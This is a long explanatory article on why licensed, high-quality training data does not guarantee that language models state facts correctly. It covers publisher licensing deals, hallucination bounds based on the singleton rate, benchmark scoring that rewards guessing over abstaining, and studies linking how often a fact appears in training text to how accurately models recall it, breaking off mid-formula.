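# Why licensed, high-quality data does not guarantee that AI models get facts right

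## What a data licence provides and what factual accuracy requires

Licensed data is content that an AI developer may use under a contract with its owner, such as a newspaper's archive, an encyclopedia, a run of scientific journals or a library of captioned photographs. Buyers include the companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They pay partly because they hope better text will produce more accurate answers. Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, had logged 99 such deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). But a model trained on a correct article, or given one with the user's question, can still misstate what the article says.

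In January 2025, International Business Times carried an article by the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reporting that AFP had made a profit of 1.1 million euros in 2023. The article put AFP's revenue for that year at 320.1 million euros, including 113.3 million from the French state as compensation for the agency's public-interest mission. Suppose a developer licenses AFP's archive and trains a model on it, and a user then asks the model what profit AFP made in 2023.

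### From the archive to the answer

First, the article has to be in the training text. Delivering the archive does not guarantee this, because developers filter what they collect, remove duplicates and decide how much weight to give each source. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) took all of these steps in *The Common Pile v0.1* with eight terabytes of freely reusable text before training models on it.

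The next step is encoding, the storage of the fact in the model. Most of the information in a model comes from pretraining, in which the developer has it predict each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it. The model's output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, typically billions of them. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Whatever remains of the article is a small change to weights that are also used for every other text, and there is no file of the article for the model to open later. The model has encoded AFP's profit if it supplies 1.1 million euros when given the article's exact wording up to that figure.

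Most users will ask how much money AFP made, or perhaps which news agency earned 1.1 million euros in 2023, rather than type the first half of AFP's sentence. The model then has to recall the fact, producing it in a form or direction that did not appear in training. Recall can fail even when the model has encoded the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that recall was the main bottleneck in the strongest models, where failures were concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions.

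Finally, the model has to report the fact correctly or abstain by telling the user that it does not know. If the model only partly recalls the fact, "AFP" and "2023" may bring up several sums in millions of euros, none much more probable than the rest. The model may then give the right sum, abstain, or answer 113.3 million, which would be a hallucination, meaning a plausible statement that is false or that its source does not support. Which of these happens depends in part on post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model on example answers and graded attempts so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing text. Abstaining avoids giving the user a false figure, but it does not tell them AFP's profit.

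A training licence directly affects only one of these four steps, the inclusion of the text. The other three depend on how the developer trains the model and on how the fact appears across all the training data.

Retrieval augmentation lets a model answer without having to encode a fact in its weights and recall it. Software turns the question into a search, selects the passages that seem most relevant from an index of documents, and adds them to the model's input. The model writes its answer from this longer input, with its weights unchanged. It no longer needs AFP's profit as parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights without looking anything up. But the search has to find the right article, and the model has to take the right one of three similar-looking sums from it. Retrieved text also does not always appear in the answer. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a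 library nobody is paying for*, cites AirOps research covering more than 548,000 pages, in which only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in the final answers. Pachal adds that pages without a citation can still shape an answer, so the other 85% may also have contributed.

### Permission, accuracy and exposure

The phrase "licensed, high-quality data" conflates permission to use a text, the text's accuracy, and the model's exposure to its facts, meaning how often and in what wording each fact appears. A text can have any of these without the others.

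Legal permission to use text implies little about its content, as the Common Pile shows. Kandpal and colleagues limited this collection to text in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, modify and share a work for any purpose. It includes encyclopedias and research papers, but also chat logs from the forums of the Ubuntu operating system, books old enough to be out of copyright, and automatic transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. A transcript with a wrong number in it would still meet the licensing requirement. Permission can also be hard to establish, because people often repost works they do not own under licences they had no right to attach, a practice known as licence laundering.

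The team trained two models of seven billion weights each on this text, and both models performed about as well as those trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. This is good news for developers who want to stay within the law, but it is not evidence that permission in itself makes a model better. Researchers also mostly judge the quality of a pretraining dataset by whether it yields a capable model, rather than by checking its statements one by one.

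A news agency or a reference publisher can more plausibly offer accuracy, but accurate text can become outdated. AFP's 2023 profit of 1.1 million euros won't change, but the name of its chief executive, correct in the January 2025 article, will be wrong once someone else takes the job. AFP's archive goes back to 1983, so even a flawless copy of it would contain many statements that were true when the agency published them and are false now.

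Exposure, or how often a model sees a fact in training, is the hardest requirement for a buyer to judge from a contract. The agency's annual profit is a long-tail fact that probably appears in few documents, and a licence for the archive adds only the mentions the archive contains. Removing duplicates may reduce that number further. The wording also matters. AFP's sentence names the agency and then gives the sum, which prepares a model poorly for a question that gives the sum and asks for the agency.

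### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining a single quantity, the loss, measures how well the model is doing. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Treat each sum of money as one token, for simplicity, and use natural logarithms. If the model gave "1.1 million" a probability of 0.6 at the right place in AFP's sentence, that token adds 0.51 to the loss. If it gave only 0.1, the token adds 2.30. Training changes the weights so as to bring the total down.

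The loss formula contains only tokens and probabilities. It has no term for whether a sentence is true or whether it came from a news agency or an anonymous forum. If the training text contained ten copies of AFP's sentence, one of them with the misprint "11 million", the loss would be lowest when the model gave the correct figure a probability of 0.9 and the misprint 0.1, because those are their frequencies. If nine copies had the misprint, the model with the lowest loss would usually get AFP's profit wrong.

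Developers can try to counteract this by dropping unreliable sources or repeating trusted ones so that they count for more. A model may also learn cues to reliability without anyone intending it, because an agency's name at the top of an article helps to predict the text that follows. In post-training, developers can reward correct answers to questions for which they have an answer key. But nobody checks a model on every figure in a news archive, and for most of the archive the model is trained only to predict the text.

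### Two senses of grounding

The word "grounding" causes some confusion because it has more than one meaning. In one sense, a model's answers are grounded if they are true, including those it gives from memory. In another, an answer is grounded if it is faithful to a document the system has supplied. The media trade uses the word even more loosely. Digiday's *WTF is AI ‘grounding’ licensing* treats it as more or less another name for retrieval.

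The two senses differ when the document is wrong. If the supplied article had the misprint, a model that answered "11 million" would be faithful to the article but wrong. A model that ignored the article and recalled 1.1 million would be right, but its answer would not be faithful to the article. Full factual grounding requires a statement to be true and supported by an identifiable source. With an accurate licensed article, an answer can meet both requirements, provided that the system finds the article and the model follows it.

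### What the deals cover

Some contracts cover both training and retrieval. The New York Times made its first generative AI licensing deal, with Amazon, in May 2025. According to the newspaper, as reported in Reuters' *New York Times partners with Amazon for first AI licensing deal* (2025), Amazon may display summaries and short excerpts of Times content in products such as the voice assistant Alexa, and may train its own general-purpose models on that content.

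AFP's January 2025 deal with the French developer Mistral AI covers only retrieval. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, can draw on about 38 million archived articles and the 2,300 that the agency adds each day, but Mistral may not train its models on them. Arthur Mensch, the company's founder, described the content as "a module that connects to our system and can be disconnected" when the contract ends, International Business Times reported. Information learned in training can't be disconnected from a model's weights in this way. The contract doesn't add AFP's profit figure to the weights, though training on a copy of the article from the open web might.

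Licensing deals have put more emphasis on retrieval since the early agreements. By Kelly's count in The Media Copilot, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while by September 2026 roughly 40 to 50 percent emphasised it. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so these figures show the direction of the change more reliably than its size. One reason for the shift is that a model's training text ends months before many of its users ask their questions, so information about anything that happened in between has to come from retrieval.

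Developers still pay to put journalism into models. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta struck seven multi-year deals in December 2025 to incorporate publishers' content into its model Llama, and that News Corp later signed one worth up to $50 million a year. The publishers have disclosed little about the terms, and "incorporate" could cover training, retrieval or both. Apple was more specific when it announced its partnerships on 30 November 2026. Its assistant Siri AI will use past and current reporting from publishers including the BBC, the Guardian and the Associated Press (AP) in its answers, with links to the sources. The announcement does not mention training.

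Payment is also moving towards fees for use. According to Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence in November 2026. Under that licence, a publisher's share depends on how much of its content goes into an answer and whether the answer credits the publisher. By that description, the AP would earn as much from an answer that credited it but got its figures wrong as from one that got them right.

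### Why buyers and publishers expect better answers

There are good reasons to expect licences to improve accuracy. A model cannot recall a report it never trained on or retrieve an article it is not allowed to access. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), which argues for a marketplace in licensed content, points out that much authoritative text is behind paywalls or in specialised archives. Without a licence, a system has to rely on what the open web has on the same subject, which may be a second-hand summary, an outdated page or nothing. A licence provides text that reporters and editors have checked, along with a feed that is updated as events happen. If the product links to its sources, readers can also verify its answers. Accuracy can matter a great deal, as in Microsoft's example of a user who asks whether two medications interact.

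Publishers and developers expect licensed content to improve AI answers. Kristin Heitmann, the AP's chief revenue officer, said of the agency's agreement with Apple that "accurate answers start with factual, nonpartisan and independent reporting" (AP, 2026). Apple promised responses that would be "even more timely and accurate", and Mistral AI's *Purr-fectly informed* (2025) promised "enhanced factuality" from the AFP deal. Microsoft reports that premium content "meaningfully improves response quality" in its own tests of its assistant, Copilot.

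This argument is strong when missing text causes the error, because supplying the text removes the cause. It is much weaker for errors that arise later, in encoding, recall or the reading of a retrieved page, so "start" is the right verb in Heitmann's sentence. Microsoft gave no figures for its tests, and "response quality" may include completeness and style as well as truth. All of these statements come from companies with something to sell, and outside audits have found that a deal with a publisher did not guarantee correct citation of its articles.

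### How to find where a fact is lost

No single kind of study follows a fact the whole way from the training text to a model's answer. Mathematical theory can show, under stated assumptions, that a model will make some errors even if its training text contains none, but it cannot predict how often a particular product will make them. Researchers can also count how often facts appear in real training text and compare those counts with models' scores. This shows how closely accuracy tracks frequency, but not whether frequency is the cause, since facts that people write about often may be easier to learn for other reasons. Experiments that add invented facts to the training text give stronger evidence about the cause, because researchers control how often the facts appear and in what words. However, the setting is artificial and the models are often small.

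Retraining a model with and without publishers' content comes closest to testing what a buyer would want to know, but the cost of training limits how large the models can be. Influence functions require less computation. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were missing, so they can indicate whether a correct answer depends on the passage that states the fact or on something else, although these estimates are approximate and uncertain. Tests of finished models can separate facts that a model never encoded from facts that it encoded but cannot recall. Image collections raise the same problem, because a photograph can be authentic and properly licensed while the accompanying text describes something that it does not show.

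To test retrieval, researchers can give a model the right document and measure how often it still answers wrongly, which separates errors in reading the source from errors in finding it. Auditors instead put questions to the products people use. This comes closest to the user's experience, but an auditor outside the company often cannot tell whether the search or the model caused an error.

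## Theory: why error-free training text still leaves a model with errors

A model trained only on a licensed archive without a single false sentence can still make things up. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a million of them does not help anyone work out another. The proof does not apply to facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model that has learned the rule can get this right even if nobody has ever written it down.

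For arbitrary facts, a model that predicts text well will produce false statements at a rate close to the share of those facts it has not seen. Developers can estimate that share by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

### What calibration means for a model that writes

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. Let p(y) be how often a statement y occurs in the kind of text the training sample came from, and g(y) how often the model produces it when writing freely, with no question to answer. Now put all the statements to which the model gives the same probability into one group, B. The model is calibrated if, in every group,

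g(y) = p(B) / |B|

where p(B) is the group's total share of real text and |B| is the number of statements in the group. Miscalibration measures the departure from this rule. It is half the sum, over all statements, of the gap between the two sides, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to each of 100 statements about birthdays, for a total of 10%. It is calibrated on this group if the statements together make up 10% of real text. Ten of them might be true, each making up 1% of the text, while the other ninety are false and never occur. The model would still be calibrated, but 90% of what it wrote from this group would be false.

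Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies, as with the misprint in AFP's sentence. A model that gave zero probability to statements it had not seen would have an infinite loss the first time one of them turned up, so to predict well it has to reserve some probability for them.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

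The Good-Turing estimate, which came from Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953, can be used to decide how much probability to hold back for unseen items. The chance that the next item will be new is about equal to the share of items so far that have occurred exactly once, called the singleton rate. If we remove a random statement from the training text, the remaining text will lack it only if it occurred exactly once. The removed statement is as good a sample of future text as any other, so the singleton rate estimates how often future text will state a fact that the training text lacks.

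A well-calibrated model therefore assigns roughly that much probability to unseen statements. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and for most arbitrary facts there are far more plausible falsehoods than truths, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala turn this argument into a bound. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true ÷ false) − 7/√n

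Here n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact, and true ÷ false is the number of true statements of the relevant kind divided by the number of plausible false ones. The formula includes this ratio because a model that guesses blindly among unseen statements will occasionally pick a true one. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample.

### A worked example

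Take 10,000 short biographical notices, all true, each giving one person's birthday and town of birth. In 2,000 of them the person appears nowhere else in the collection. The other 8,000 cover just 500 people, with 16 notices each. The singleton rate is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%. (It is easy to get this wrong. Four fifths of the *people* appear only once, but the estimate counts notices.)

If there are 365 possible days and, say, 1,000 possible towns, each person has one true combination and 364,999 false ones, so the ratio term is less than 0.001. The sampling term is 7 ÷ √10,000, or 0.07. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least about 13% of the notices it writes will be false. With ten million notices and the same singleton rate, the sampling term is close to zero and the minimum rises to nearly 20%.

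The example includes towns because birthdays alone would give only 364 false statements for each true one. The ratio term would then be 0.82, and the bound would be uninformative. The example also does not strictly meet the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because a notice about one person rules out every other birthday for that person. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by multiplying the ratio term by a factor that compares the most likely unseen statement with the average one. Even a factor of ten would leave the term below 0.01 here.

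### Which errors the bound explains

The 2,000 singletons serve only to estimate how much is missing from the training text. The errors that the bound guarantees are false statements that the model produces in place of facts it never saw. The singletons themselves are in the training text, and the model might reproduce every one of them correctly.

The bound also does not imply that a model must make errors about facts that it has seen several times. Kalai and Vempala show this by constructing a crude algorithm that memorises every fact in its training text and spreads a probability equal to the singleton rate evenly over everything else. With high probability it is almost perfectly calibrated, and it never hallucinates at more than the singleton rate. There is therefore no statistical reason for a model to exceed that rate. Invented references to books and articles, a well-known failing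 of chatbots, probably need a different explanation, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited storage capacity as one possibility.

However accurate a licensed archive is, it cannot prevent errors about matters outside it. A model trained on thousands of company reports learns what a sentence about annual profit looks like, and it can then write one about a company that none of the reports covered. Adding an archive helps with the facts it contains but does not necessarily reduce the singleton rate. Much of a local newspaper's value to a developer is that it may be the only publication to report a council vote or print an obituary, but that also makes many of its facts singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears exactly once stays about the same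 as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

The bound assumes an idealised setting in which every document is true and independent of the others, the world does not change, and nobody asks the model anything. Most departures from this setting, such as errors in the text or unusual questions, should lead to more errors. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some features of real text could lower the minimum error rate. For example, documents usually contain many facts. The bound is more useful as evidence that a cause of error exists than as a forecast of any model's error rate.

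### Testing the relationship in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination follows the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it and take little enough compute to train by the thousand. They trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year, then had it generate 10,000 records of its own. By controlling how often each training record was repeated, they varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100%. As it increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

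That is half the slope one would expect from the singleton rate alone, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. Miao and Kearns confirmed the direction of the relationship. They did not try to check the inequality term by term, because the exact coefficients varied a good deal with the type of model and the data.

They then deliberately made the models worse calibrated. Counting 312 training records (about 6% of the total) twice halved hallucination in some cases, although the singleton rate had not changed. The repetition made the model assign too much probability to some of the facts it had learned, so less of its output was about facts it had not learned.

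The same method worked, though less consistently, on larger models that Miao and Kearns trained further on invented biographies. With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times towards the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in T5-small, an older Google model. In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, hallucination fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start. Repetition at the end made them hallucinate more. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot developer could expect.

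The drop in hallucinations did not bring better answers. Miao and Kearns also asked the models to complete prompts such as a name followed by "'s birthday is". T5-small's error rate on these prompts stayed about level after the late repetition, but kept falling slowly with ordinary training. A model can hallucinate less in free writing by keeping to the facts it has learned best, which does little for a user who asks about anything else. Still, the experiments give developers a reason to reconsider removing every duplicate from an archive they have paid for.

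### Writing a statement is harder than judging one

Kalai and Vempala's proof covers a model that writes freely and cannot decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to questions and abstentions by comparing generation with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, each appearing as often as it does in real text, and the other half are false statements picked at random from the set E of all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. Count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as "invalid" otherwise. Then

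error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid ÷ false) − miscalibration

where miscalibration now means something weaker than before: the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of real text that lies above the threshold.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. If the model wrongly accepts a false statement, that statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, which is more than twice as much. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects true statements that make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the test. Statements below the threshold make up about 10% of a calibrated model's output. True statements can account for very little of that 10%, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

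Low miscalibration is a reasonable assumption for a pretrained model. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities up or down together would reduce the loss, and training is not finished until it has made such a simple correction.

The comparison is useful because researchers have studied errors of judgement for decades and know several causes. Missing information is one, and it brings back the singleton rate. For questions with a single correct answer that follows no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

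error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where N is the number of training examples. This version can handle plain birthdays, since 2/364 is only about 0.005, but it needs much more data. With 10,000 examples the term in N is 0.90 and the bound is empty. With ten million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model would answer at least about 15% of birthday questions wrongly.

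The bound holds even if the training text contains many examples of people saying "I don't know". A model that imitates text learns how often people abstain on a question, and that frequency need not depend on what the model itself has seen.

A model can also make errors because it is unsuited to the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however good its training text is. Modern models use far more of the preceding text, but some tasks still suit them poorly. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which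 has one. It processes text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right.

### Can a model escape by giving up calibration?

All these bounds subtract a term for miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model can have a lower error rate than they would require of a well-calibrated one. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam found that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that post-training made it less so. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, since post-training reduces hallucination but makes calibration somewhat worse. They reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable.

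But poor calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a simpler property than calibration makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text, and that its innovation rate is the share of its output made up of such statements.

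One direction is obvious. If all the training text is true, a false statement must come from outside it, so a model that hallucinates also innovates. For the other direction, let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements that the model has not seen. Das and Srivastava prove that, for a suitable failure probability q,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(q|U|))

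with probability at least 1 − q. In the example of the biographical notices, K/|U| is about 1 in 365,000. Allowing a 1% chance of failure, more than 99% of what a model wrote beyond its training text would be false. Calibration does not come into it. A model might spread its guesses over many unseen statements, most of which are false, or stake everything on one, which is almost certainly false too. Nor does the size of the training text appear in the formula. More text helps only if it leads the model to innovate less.

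This result depends largely on its assumptions. If true statements are rare and nothing distinguishes them from false ones, any guess will almost certainly be wrong. Those assumptions fit birthdays, but they don't fit a model that adds two numbers, translates a sentence or draws a conclusion from an article, because it can produce statements that are not in its training text and may well be correct.

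The paper's experiments do little to settle how far the result extends. In one, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had a person and four language models decide whether each new text could be a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate, but whether a text reads like a review has little to do with whether its claims are true. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination even while innovation continues.

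The framework is also useful for thinking about retrieval. The documents a system can fetch count as part of what the model has observed, so a licensed archive gives the model more statements it can safely repeat. The model can still hallucinate when it makes a statement found in neither the training text nor the archive.

### Can enough data make errors negligible?

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as one likes, given enough good data and a suitable algorithm. This seems at first to contradict the argument above, but they are responding to a separate group of results from computability theory, the study of what any computer program can do. Those results show that every language model must give wrong answers to infinitely many inputs. Suzuki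 and colleagues argue that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability, so users might almost never encounter one.

Suzuki and colleagues are right about that, and their result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's. As a sample comes to include nearly every fact that people write about, the missing share falls towards zero and so does the minimum hallucination rate. However, the algorithm in their proof stores every question in the training text with its answer and returns a blank for anything else, so the text has to include nearly every question up to a certain length. With 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, whereas developers train models on trillions of tokens. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data needed can be huge and do not propose the method for practical use. They also show that no algorithm can do much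 better in the worst case without assumptions about how language or the world works.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem takes its training documents from exactly the distribution that the model is meant to match. The text's only shortcoming is that it is finite, as any archive is. Suzuki and colleagues set the theorem aside because they misread it as concerning training text that differs from the real world.

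### Abstention, and why models guess instead

The practical way to avoid these errors is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain when they are uncertain. Post-training could teach a chatbot to do this.

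Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing over abstaining. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model's best guess at AFP's 2023 profit has a 25% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.25 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", so developers who select models by their scores will tend to select those that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though perhaps less than it gave for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

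They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses one point, the guess about AFP is worth 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 points on average, so the model does better to abstain. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. With a penalty of three points, that chance must be above 75%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while wrong ones fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would probably consider that an improvement, but GPT-5 would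 have dropped seven percentage points on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the questions included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

These results show that accuracy scores discourage abstention, which is a useful safeguard. They do not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from such scores, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any models under different scoring rules. Developers can reward abstention in post-training regardless of what leaderboards count. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer is easier in a test than in ordinary use, where, as Kalai and colleagues note, people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it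 answers.

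## Counting facts in training text: how frequency predicts accuracy

Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns facts that the training text lacks. Models also make mistakes about facts that the text contains, far more often when few documents mention them. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents that mention a fact, so going from 10 to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

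### How to count a fact

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many training documents give AFP's profit for 2023. The simplest method is to search for an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. A search for an exact sentence misses every article that words the fact differently, while a search for "AFP" also finds documents about alpha-fetoprotein, which doctors measure in blood tests.

Entity linking software uses the surrounding words to decide which person, place or organisation a name refers to, and attaches a unique identifier to it. Researchers can then count the documents that mention two entities together, as a rough proxy for the number that state the fact connecting them. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, the team counted documents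 that mention both Dante and Florence, whether or not they say he was born there. When the team read one matched document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had some relevant information, and 40% had none.

Abbreviations cause a similar problem, since "CA" can mean cancer or California. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched for documents from which a model could learn clinical abbreviations. They had a language model read a sample of the matches to estimate how many used the clinical meaning, then scaled each count down to reflect that share. The corrected counts had correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with the accuracy of various models, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for the raw counts. Counting matches without checking their meaning can therefore make frequency look less important than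 it is.

Many developers do not publish their training text, so researchers need a proxy for how often a fact appears in it, such as the number of views of a Wikipedia page or the number of scholarly works on a topic. These proxies measure how much attention a subject gets, and only indirectly how often a fact appeared in a particular model's training text.

### The early evidence

Kandpal and colleagues compared their counts with how accurately several model families answered trivia questions. The largest model was BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights). It answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as a version of BLOOM with 560 million parameters.

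Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered a second set of questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not more confusing. But these people were reading the answers rather than remembering them, so rare facts could still be harder to memorise for some reason other than their rarity.

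In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views instead of counts in training text. They wrote 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation was. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better almost entirely on questions about popular subjects. These models are several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to what a chatbot can do now, but later work has found the same pattern in newer models.

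The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was only about 0.1 in the weakest model and 0.4 in the strongest. One reason is that models can guess. A model may infer a person's nationality from their name even if that person never appeared in its training data, and "red" is often the right answer to a question about something's colour. For questions about countries, accuracy was high and had no clear relationship with popularity.

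### What exact counts leave unexplained

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) removed much of the counting error by labelling the training text, English Wikipedia, with the entities each passage mentions. The labels came from editors' hyperlinks, entity linking, and software that works out what expressions such as "the team" or "his" refer to. They covered about 400 million mentions of seven million entities. At least 97% of the passages retrieved for an entity using these labels did mention it. That figure fell as low as 84% with an exact-name search, and to 27% with a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names.

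They then trained 12 models on this text, the largest with a billion parameters, and saved thousands of intermediate versions. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views, and better than counts of the subject or the answer alone. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

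Even these precise counts did not fully predict which facts a model would get right. Gottesman and colleagues tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps. It learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in only 1 to 10 passages, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. The point in training at which a fact appeared made some difference, and the pattern varied between types of fact, such as a person's religion and the country a place is in.

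The wording of the passages may also affect accuracy. Among the most frequent facts, the model tended to answer correctly when a larger share of the passages named both entities instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". This could matter for journalism, since a news story often names its subject once and then switches to "the agency" or "the minister". But the difference did not appear for the rarest facts, and nobody has yet tested whether wording causes it by rewriting the passages and retraining the model.

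Accuracy also depends on which name a question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. One model, Pythia-12B, identified David Guetta as a DJ but Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, as an actor. In a preliminary test of that model, 23.7% of answers changed between right and wrong when only the name changed. Accuracy depended both on how often the training text used that particular name and on how often it mentioned the person under any name, so counts of a single name only partly predict it.

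Liu, Wang and colleagues found a much higher correlation than Mallen's team had, partly because they measured it differently. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), they followed 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of the open model OLMo-7B. In the last version they tested, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens of training but strong after 125 billion.

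A probability of recall is an average over facts with similar counts, so it hides the exceptions. Liu and colleagues tried to predict whether the model would get individual English facts right. Their best rule predicted a right answer if at least 108 documents mentioned both entities, and it was correct for 82% of facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English facts correctly, so predicting that it was always right would have been almost as accurate.

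In other languages the model recalled many facts that fell below the cut-off, including 330 of the 1,197 in Russian. Liu and colleagues attribute these mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. Some may be lucky guesses, since many were about continents or religions, which have few possible answers. Counts are also less reliable for languages that share an alphabet, because a document that mentions "France" and "Paris" may be in French or English.

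### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one equation. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the references against bibliographic databases, and the models received a quality score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models whose sizes are public and which use all their parameters for every token, the best fit was

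quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

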